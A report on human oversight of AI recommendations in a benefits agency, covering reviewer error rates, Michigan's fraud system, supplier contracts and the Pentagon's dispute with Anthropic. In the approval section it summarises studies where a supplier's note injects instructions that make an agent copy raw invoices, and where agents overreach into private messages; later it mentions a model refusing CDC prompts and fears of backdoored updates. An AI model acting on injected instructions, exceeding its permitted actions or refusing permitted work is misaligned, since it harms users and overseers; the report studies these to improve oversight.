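If a system makes recommendations on 10,000 claims and 4% are wrong, it produces 400 errors. If caseworkers catch 40% of them, they correct 160 and leave 240. If they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,600 correct recommendations, they add 96 errors, for a total of 336. If they wrongly overturn 2%, they add 192, for a total of 432, which is more than the 400 errors the agency would have made without review.

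Rearranging the condition gives the error rate above which review helps:

e > f / (c + f)

If caseworkers catch 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct results, their review reduces total errors only when the system's error rate is above 4.8%. Review has less room to help as the system becomes more accurate. If the integrator cut the error rate to 1%, caseworkers who caught 40% of errors would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about one correct result in 250 to reduce total errors.

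The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may not. Suppose all 10,000 recommendations were refusals. The 160 corrections would then give benefits to people who qualified, while the 192 new errors would be payments to people who did not. If the agency considers a wrong refusal twice as harmful as a wrong payment, human review would still do more good than harm. The law may also require a person to decide, even if review increases the number of errors.

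### Officials faced with faulty scores

Ben Green doubts that reviewers catch many errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people often cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm by creating a false sense of security, which leads agencies to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected and then avoid responsibility for the results. In the formula, these policies assume a high c, which nobody has measured.

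Some of the best evidence that reviewers do catch errors comes from a real office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused some of the scores to be miscalculated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

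Although the fault affected the history used in the score, the call workers could still look up the correct history in the county's data system. Many reviewers lack that advantage, including a caseworker who sees only the passages that the claims product retrieved. The study also shows only that the call workers resisted wrong scores more than right ones, not that they caught most of the errors.

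Experiments in the Netherlands gave mixed results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

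The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither extra trust in the algorithm nor the stereotype effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, so these officials may have been unusually alert.

These experiments weaken the claim that people trust machines blindly. But they compare two sources of advice, and a person could follow both too readily. Where the stereotype effect occurs, an average catch rate (c) can also mislead. If caseworkers catch 45% of wrong refusals for most claimants but only 15% for one ethnic group, review widens the gap between that group and other claimants.

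### Reviewing a language model's answers

The test closest to a benefits office comes from Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules and was asked not to look anything up. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

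Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got 76% right, but they would have scored at least 96% by copying its answers. Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare correct and incorrect suggestions directly. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without a suggestion, 72.9% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with an incorrect one. So c was 18.5% and f was 27.1%. If the benefits agency's caseworkers performed like this on 10,000 claims with a 4% error rate, their review would increase the number of errors from 400 to more than 2,900.

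The agency's own staff should do better than that, because most of the 35 questions were hard, the Los Angeles caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes instead of specialising in one, and they typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. But knowing the subject gave caseworkers only limited protection. On easy questions, which most unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

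Community health workers in India did somewhat better on questions with clear answers, such as vaccination schedules. According to *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so c is about 41% and f is about 15%.

People who reviewed computer code caught a similar share of errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced plausible code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A caseworker's stated certainty is therefore weak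 evidence that she was right.

### Approving an agent's actions

If the claims product could request records or send letters by itself, caseworkers might have to approve each action. An action can look harmless but be wrong because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

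In one test, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four versions of an approval screen. When the screen gave a short description of the action, they approved 55% of unsafe requests and 92% of legitimate ones. The fullest version showed the user's original restriction, the history of the file and a statement of what the action would do. With it, they approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33.

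In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

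Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. If the benefits agency let each caseworker choose which actions needed her approval, she could likewise ask to be consulted and still approve actions that overreach.

The table puts these results into the terms of the formula.

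| Study and task | Errors caught (c) | Correct results overturned (f) | Review helps if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues, food stamp rules | 18.5% | 27.1% | 59% |
| *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, clear questions | 41.3% | 15.3% | 27% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 16% |
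| Yan, approving every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 9% |

People caught far more unsafe requests with the fullest screen than with the short description, but they also blocked more legitimate requests, so the break-even rate hardly changed. The fullest screen is still worth having where errors are common or where an unsafe action does much more harm than blocking a legitimate one.

If every error counted equally, none of these reviewers would have improved a product that errs on 4% of claims. That comparison is rough because 39% and 50% of the proposed actions in the two agent studies were bad. Reviewers who see one error in every 25 claims would probably approve more outputs, both right and wrong, which would lower both c and f.

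A much larger test suggests how far c can fall. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

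Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated reviewer the default in its own product. It did not report how often people or the software wrongly blocked safe commands, so f is unknown for both. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. But the decline over a session should still concern an agency whose caseworkers approve recommendations all day.

### What Michigan found when it rechecked its fraud cases

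Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment benefit fraud. In most cases the system made the finding without any human decision. People lost tax refunds and part of their wages, and some faced criminal charges.

One cause of error was that employers reported wages by the quarter, and a quarterly total doesn't show which weeks a person worked. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and February and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter.

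The state first rechecked 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). It then extended the recheck to all 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

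| Original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

About 9,900 findings were wrong despite some human involvement, but the figures can't show whether investigators cut the error rate in half. The recheck covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. The cases that went to investigators may also have differed from the rest.

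The agency said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. An investigator who checked only whether the amounts matched could have confirmed every one of those findings. To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the specific point the system got wrong, which in Michigan was often intent.

WKAR (2017) reported that Michigan agreed to refund $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case. According to a statement in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), staff contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. These contacts give them evidence that the computer lacks, much as the data system did for Allegheny County's call workers.

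### What raises or lowers the two rates

More time probably helps reviewers catch errors, though by an uncertain amount. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is time spent on the repair itself, so it overstates how much extra time would help. But successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which suggests that they were reading or thinking.

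An agency can find that time by reviewing fewer claims. Reviewing 2,000 claims for 20 minutes each takes as long as reviewing 10,000 for four minutes each. Suppose the agency picks the 2,000 riskiest claims, such as those with gaps in the medical record, and these contain 240 of the 400 errors. Even if the longer reviews were no better, with c still at 40% and f at 2%, caseworkers would correct 96 errors and add about 35. That would leave about 339 errors, compared with 432 if they reviewed all 10,000 claims. The agency would have to choose the claims well, and any rule that only a person may refuse a claim would limit how many reviews it could cut.

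It also matters whether reviewers form their own view before seeing the system's recommendation. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who always received an algorithm's advice responded to it weakly and often missed the cases where it was most useful. Predictions were more accurate when people made their own first and received advice only if the algorithm's assessment was likely to be better. The caseworker could likewise record her own view before seeing the recommendation. This would take nearly as long as deciding the claim unaided, so the agency might reserve it for difficult claims.

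A clearer explanation of what the system did can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display that shows what an agent did and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The claims product's paragraph of reasons could have the same effect on a caseworker.

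*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that officials may also follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility. If a caseworker accepts a wrong refusal, she can blame the product, but if she overrules a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. Workload also encourages caseworkers to accept the system's output. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

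Making overrides harder, for example by requiring a long form for each one, tends to lower both c, the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct, and f, the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Suppose it halves both. If f was 1%, review used to cut 400 errors to 336 and now cuts them only to 368. If f was 2%, review used to raise the total to 432 and now raises it to 416. The form reduces the effect of review in both cases, which helps only if review was adding more errors than it removed. Asking for one sentence of evidence instead might discourage careless overrides while deterring fewer careful ones.

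Skill is harder to protect because it fades slowly. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it compared different people, so it doesn't show anyone losing skill. But one person in the researchers' earlier interviews said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. A new caseworker who has never decided a claim without the product may have little skill of their own to rely on.

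*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* also raises the concern that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice may absorb its biases into their own judgment. The agency could have caseworkers decide 5% of claims without the product, which is 500 claims a month, or 250 hours of work. The results would also give the agency a baseline to compare the product with.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

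The easiest figure to collect is the override rate from the inference log. In the terms of the formula, it is

e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different situations can produce the same rate. In each row of this table, caseworkers overrule 256 of 10,000 recommendations.

| Situation | Product's errors | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, careful reviewers | 300 | 240 | 16 | 76 |
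| The example with f at 1% | 400 | 160 | 96 | 336 |
| Bad product, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 200 | 56 | 1,856 |

A manager who sees only an override rate of 2.6% can't tell which row describes the office. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. That could mean 97% of requests are safe, so Anthropic needed the planted commands to find out how well people were checking.

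Review time has a similar weakness. A caseworker who accepts a 200-page file after 40 seconds has not read it, but one who takes half an hour may have left it open during lunch. Sudden changes in review time or the override rate are still worth investigating. If the override rate falls from 5% to 2% and the product has not changed, the drop is probably due to a change among the caseworkers.

### Planting errors and deciding twice

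The agency can measure c directly by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting incorrect proposals to test whether reviewers notice them, and blocking the resulting actions before they take effect. It lists this test alongside approval times, edit and rejection rates, and checks on a sample of reviews.

For the claims product, the agency could take past claims whose correct answer it is sure of, disguise them as it does when it tests the product, and attach a wrong recommendation with plausible reasons to each. The planted errors should resemble the product's real ones, such as a missing page of medical evidence, because obvious blunders would make reviewers look better than they are. The errors should also be rare, because caseworkers would soon check more carefully than usual if half the files contained them.

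Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the rate at which caseworkers catch them. If caseworkers catch 20 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. If they catch 80 out of 200, the range narrows to between about 33% and 47%. Spread over three months, 200 planted claims would make up less than 1% of the 30,000 that caseworkers see.

The agency needs blind second decisions to estimate f, because planted errors don't reveal it. In a blind second decision, an experienced official decides the claim again without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. Rechecking all 256 overrides in the example would take about 128 hours at half an hour each, and would show that 160 were right and 96 were wrong. Since nearly all the other recommendations were correct, 96 wrong overrides in 10,000 claims means f is about 1%.

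The same method can find errors that caseworkers missed, but less efficiently. About 240 errors remain among the 9,744 recommendations they accepted, so a random sample of 400 recommendations would contain about ten. Checking them would take 200 hours, and the estimate of c could plausibly lie anywhere from 27% to 55%. But the sample would contain the product's real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

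A trial in Colorado shows why the comparison should be blind and include a control group. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an LLM tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Quality staff then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

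All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but the quality staff saw no overall improvement. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's unedited drafts compared well with the questions Colorado had originally sent, which might have persuaded an agency to buy the tool. But the drafts that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial also compared well, perhaps because they had no backlog or knew that someone was watching. The tool may have helped the two adjudicators who said it often suggested new topics, but two people are too few to tell.

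Caseworkers should know that the agency plants errors, but not when. The agency should use the results to evaluate the review process and plan training, not to rank individuals. A caseworker who fears punishment for missing a planted error has a reason to overturn anything doubtful, and f will rise. Quick feedback may help. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice may explain some of the gain.

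Green proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The benefits agency could gather this evidence during a pilot, while it can still decline to buy the product, by planting 200 errors and having every override rechecked blind.

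## Who can change, stop or replace the system

Suppose the benefits agency learns from its planted errors that caseworkers catch too few of the product's mistakes, and the integrator is slow to fix them. The agency may want to stop using the product. Separately, the developer may plan to retire the model in the autumn. Either decision could disrupt 500 claims a day.

### Levers on each side

| Lever | Who can use it | Effect on the claims office | What limits it |
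|---|---|---|---|
| Update or retire the model | The developer, sometimes the host | Recommendations shift, or stop until the integrator adopts another model | Notice terms, if they reach the developer |
| Tune the safety stack or refuse requests | Any supplier that trains or filters the model | Some psychiatric reports come back without a summary | Settings and permitted refusals that the order lists |
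| End the service | Any supplier in the chain | Caseworkers decide every claim by hand | The integrator's duty to keep working during a dispute |
| Suspend use | The agency | The same, until the agency resumes | The number of caseworkers |
| Terminate the contract | The agency | The same, permanently | Payment for work already done |
| Switch supplier | The agency | Months of preparation and overlap | Money, and a new purchase |
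| Run the model itself | The agency | No outside company can withdraw the model | Engineers, hardware and a model it may copy |

Suppliers can use most of their powers over the system within minutes. The agency can suspend the product just as fast, but replacing it takes months. The integrator therefore has little reason to fear a threat to leave unless the agency has prepared to switch.

The standard federal terms for commercial purchases let the government end a contract for its own convenience, without proving fault, if it pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs. They also require the contractor to keep performing while the parties resolve a dispute. But these terms bind the integrator, not the host. If the host believes the integrator has broken its usage policy, it may still close the integrator's account, and the claims product would stop working that day.

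### Notice of a change

The final GSA clause sets several deadlines for telling the government about changes. The table compares these deadlines and the clause's exit terms with those in the March draft.

| Term | March draft | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | 30 days' notice before changing the disclosed AI systems or adding a service provider | 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing an LLM |
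| Change that makes the product worse | Notice within seven days of identifying it | Notice within seven days |
| Retired model | "Reasonable effort" to provide the successor alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Notice within five business days of the developer's own; best efforts to provide the successor |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the performance problem | "At any time" |
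| Decommissioning costs | The supplier pays reasonable costs, with no cap, if it broke the neutrality rules | The supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause |
| Export | Open formats that another system can rebuild; no technology that creates dependence | Open or standard formats; no restrictions that materially impair a move |

The seven-day rule allows notice after the change. According to FedScoop, it covers a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less accurate. The product could process 2,500 more claims before the notice arrived.

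The integrator might not have to report the sentence about treatment gaps that it added to the prompt in March, because it had not replaced an LLM and presumably thought the sentence improved recommendations. The agency can settle this by stating in its order that every prompt change is a material change.

When a developer retires a model, how much notice the agency gets depends mostly on how much the developer gives. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the integrator takes the full five business days it is allowed to pass it on, the agency has 53 days left. If the developer gives only two weeks, the same delay leaves the agency one week. Legal 500 advises integrators to put the same reporting duties into their agreements with model providers.

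Running both models for a period is more useful than notice alone, because the agency can put its 299 test claims through each and compare the recommendations. GSA's March draft gave a number of days for this, but only as a target for reasonable effort, so an agency should write its own number into the order. The draft would also have let the parties revise the change and portability terms by agreement in each order. This would have helped a careful agency, but an agency in a hurry could have agreed to give up its protections.

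### Suspension and the 25% cap

In June, GSA kept its March wording on suspension, which allowed the government to suspend an LLM "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". A supplier could have argued that no such issue existed, or that it had already fixed the problem. The supplier can't make that argument if the wording is "at any time". But those words concern use, so the agency may still owe fees. If it pays per recommendation, it owes nothing while the product is off, but under an annual subscription it could keep paying for a product that nobody uses. The order should state that fees stop too.

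The June proposal also introduced a cap on decommissioning costs and, according to Crowell & Moring, required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before a termination for cause. If the agency's order is worth $2 million, the September cap limits the integrator's liability for decommissioning to $500,000. That could cover exporting the records and disconnecting the product, but little of the cost of deciding thousands of claims by hand.

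A cap on decommissioning costs is reasonable in principle. A small integrator cannot price an unlimited risk, and the companies most willing to accept one may be those that could never pay. The agency may also have claims under the standard terms that the cap probably doesn't limit, such as a claim for the extra cost of a replacement.

### What an export leaves behind

Vendor lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier it would rather leave because switching would cost too much. In April 2025 the White House budget office addressed this in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum directs agencies to seek terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear pricing. It applies to solicitations issued from October 2025 and to contract options that agencies exercise after that. An agency with an earlier contract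 may therefore have its best chance to add these terms when it decides whether to extend.

Legal 500 connects the GSA clause's export and deletion duties to this policy and advises companies to plan the exit before the award. These duties mainly protect data, but a working claims product includes much more than data. The following timetable assumes the agency has already chosen a new integrator and nothing goes badly wrong.

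| Weeks | Work | What carries over from the old product |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Export the logs and claims, and compare the counts | Nearly everything |
| 1–10 | Write new prompts and set up document search | The eligibility rules, but perhaps not the old prompts |
| 3–14 | Connect the case system, appointments database, letters and log recorder | The agency's own technical documents |
| 8–16 | Obtain security approval | Some of the host's existing security files |
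| 15–18 | Test, correct and test again | The 299 judged claims and the matched pairs |
| 19–22 | Run both products on the same claims | The inference log, for comparison |
| 23–26 | Train caseworkers and plant errors | Very little |

The agency has the old prompts because its log contains every one. It may not be allowed to give them to a competitor, since the integrator can treat them as its own configuration or a trade secret. Even with permission, the prompts may not work as intended on another model. The integrator wrote each instruction to suit one model, and another may follow the same words too strictly or not follow them at all.

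The product finds passages with a search index built from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The GSA clause also requires the contractor to delete embeddings, indexes and any model weights it tuned for the government. Unless the contracting officer intervenes before the deletion, the new integrator has to rebuild the index from the medical files. It may have to do so anyway if its model uses different embeddings.

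The agency's own test claims are the most useful thing it can take to a new product, because caseworkers have already judged them. The old product's recommendations are a less useful standard, since a new product that reproduced all of them would also reproduce the wrong refusals.

Running both products for a month shows where they differ. If they disagree on 6% of 10,000 claims, caseworkers have 600 to examine, which takes about 300 hours. Caseworkers also have to learn which mistakes the new product makes. Someone used to looking for the missing second page of a surgeon's letter may not notice that the new product confuses two claimants with the same surname.

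The agency can manage all this while the old product still works, but a backlog builds if it has suspended the product. With the product, the office needs about 14 caseworkers, who spend 1,700 hours a month on the 3,400 recommended refusals, at half an hour each, and 440 hours on the 6,600 recommended grants, at four minutes each. Without it, the same caseworkers can decide about 4,280 claims a month, at half an hour each. The other 5,720 wait, so if switching products takes six months, the backlog exceeds 34,000.

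The agency may need to suspend the product for only some claims. If the fault affects only claims with long gaps in treatment, and there are 1,500 of those a month, five extra caseworkers could decide them by hand while the product handles the rest. The agency can also pay its integrator to keep the product working with a second developer's model and run the test claims on both models every quarter. This would roughly double the testing but shorten the wait if one developer withdrew. It would not help if the integrator itself failed.

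### An open-weight model as a fallback

An agency that holds a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer loses interest, goes bankrupt or quarrels with the government. The agency also controls the filters.

The agency could afford the computing. At the earlier estimate of 300,000 tokens per claim, the product processes 3 billion tokens a month, mostly input. If one server with eight graphics processors can handle that load and each processor rents for $2.50 an hour, two servers, including a spare, would cost about $29,000 a month. Three engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost another $50,000 a month, and the agency would first have to recruit them.

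An agency that owns a copy of the model also has to fix security flaws in the software around it, decide what the model should refuse, and notice when a change in the eligibility rules has made an old prompt wrong. The best open-weight model may be worse at reading medical evidence than the hosted one. Foreign origin also complicates the choice, because models such as Alibaba's Qwen come from China and the clause's flow-down exemption does not cover weights-only models.

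The open-weight model doesn't have to match the hosted product to be a useful fallback. If it only summarised files and found dates, and this saved ten of the 30 minutes a caseworker needs for each claim, the 14 caseworkers could decide about 6,420 claims a month instead of 4,280. The backlog would still grow, but by 3,580 claims a month instead of 5,720.

A developer can also deliver a closed model in a form that the developer can no longer access. The central question in the largest public dispute over who can stop a government's AI system was whether Anthropic had done this for the Pentagon.

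### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed two-year prototype agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

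Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

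On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. His under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting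 operations". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

The order affected agencies that were not involved in the dispute. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. VA suspended access on 3 March. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A benefits agency could lose its model in the same way, even if the product had no fault and the agency had not decided to stop using it.

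The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that US Central Command used Claude in its bombardment of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including for "target identification". The six-month transition would have allowed this, but it suggests that a model is hard to remove from work that already depends on it. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, for AI on its classified networks.

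### What Anthropic could see or switch off

Michael's fear has little support in the court record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Anthropic's role on the Pentagon's systems ended when it supplied the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

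The two restrictions were therefore only promises. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical means to prevent it and might never have found out. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, but the Pentagon, which runs the systems in question, offered nothing to contradict it. The Pentagon's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

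The risk of a harmful update is harder to dismiss, because the developer decides what each new model learns and a buyer cannot tell from the weights what it was trained to do. The court answered that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each version before approving it, and that any vendor's opaque model carries the same risk. Both points are correct, although tests can miss a backdoor. A buyer that distrusts an update can keep the old version, but it will then fall behind.

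Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, his objection was understandable, because an officer cannot plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

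A model can also refuse requests because of its training, without any action by the supplier. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result. An agency whose work involves diseases, weapons or suicide is more likely to face such refusals than sabotage, and it can find most of these refusals by testing the model on its own cases before signing the contract.

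### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The laws define the term differently, so the results conflict less than they appear to in headlines.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
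| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: order blocks the government's measures | 8 April: court declines to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. Her ruling covered both the president's order and the section 3252 designation, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by ordinary means.

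In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the other law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that training Claude to decline certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that whether the law applies depends on what the company does.

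Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems to fit a statute about sabotage better than the majority's does. Every developer trains its model to decline some tasks, so the majority's reading could expose any of them to exclusion if officials reasonably feared that a refusal might hinder them.

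Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had announced no decision by early December.

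For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies may still buy it. The section 4713 designation could spread to them after a review by several agencies, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report. An integrator that serves both the Pentagon and the benefits agency might also drop Claude for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

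### OpenAI's control from the cloud

OpenAI signed its agreement for the classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and relied on safeguards in addition to its wording on human control. According to OpenAI, the models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. The company runs the safety stack at its full discretion and can update its classifiers, the software that flags forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and the company says cleared safety researchers also take part.

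The contract documents support part of this account. The Intercept found that the February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The section on system oversight, which might explain what they or the company may monitor, is redacted. Engineers on site can notice a use that troubles them, but their job is to make the system work for the customer, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling anyone outside.

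On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The surveillance limit is firmer than the one on weapons, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

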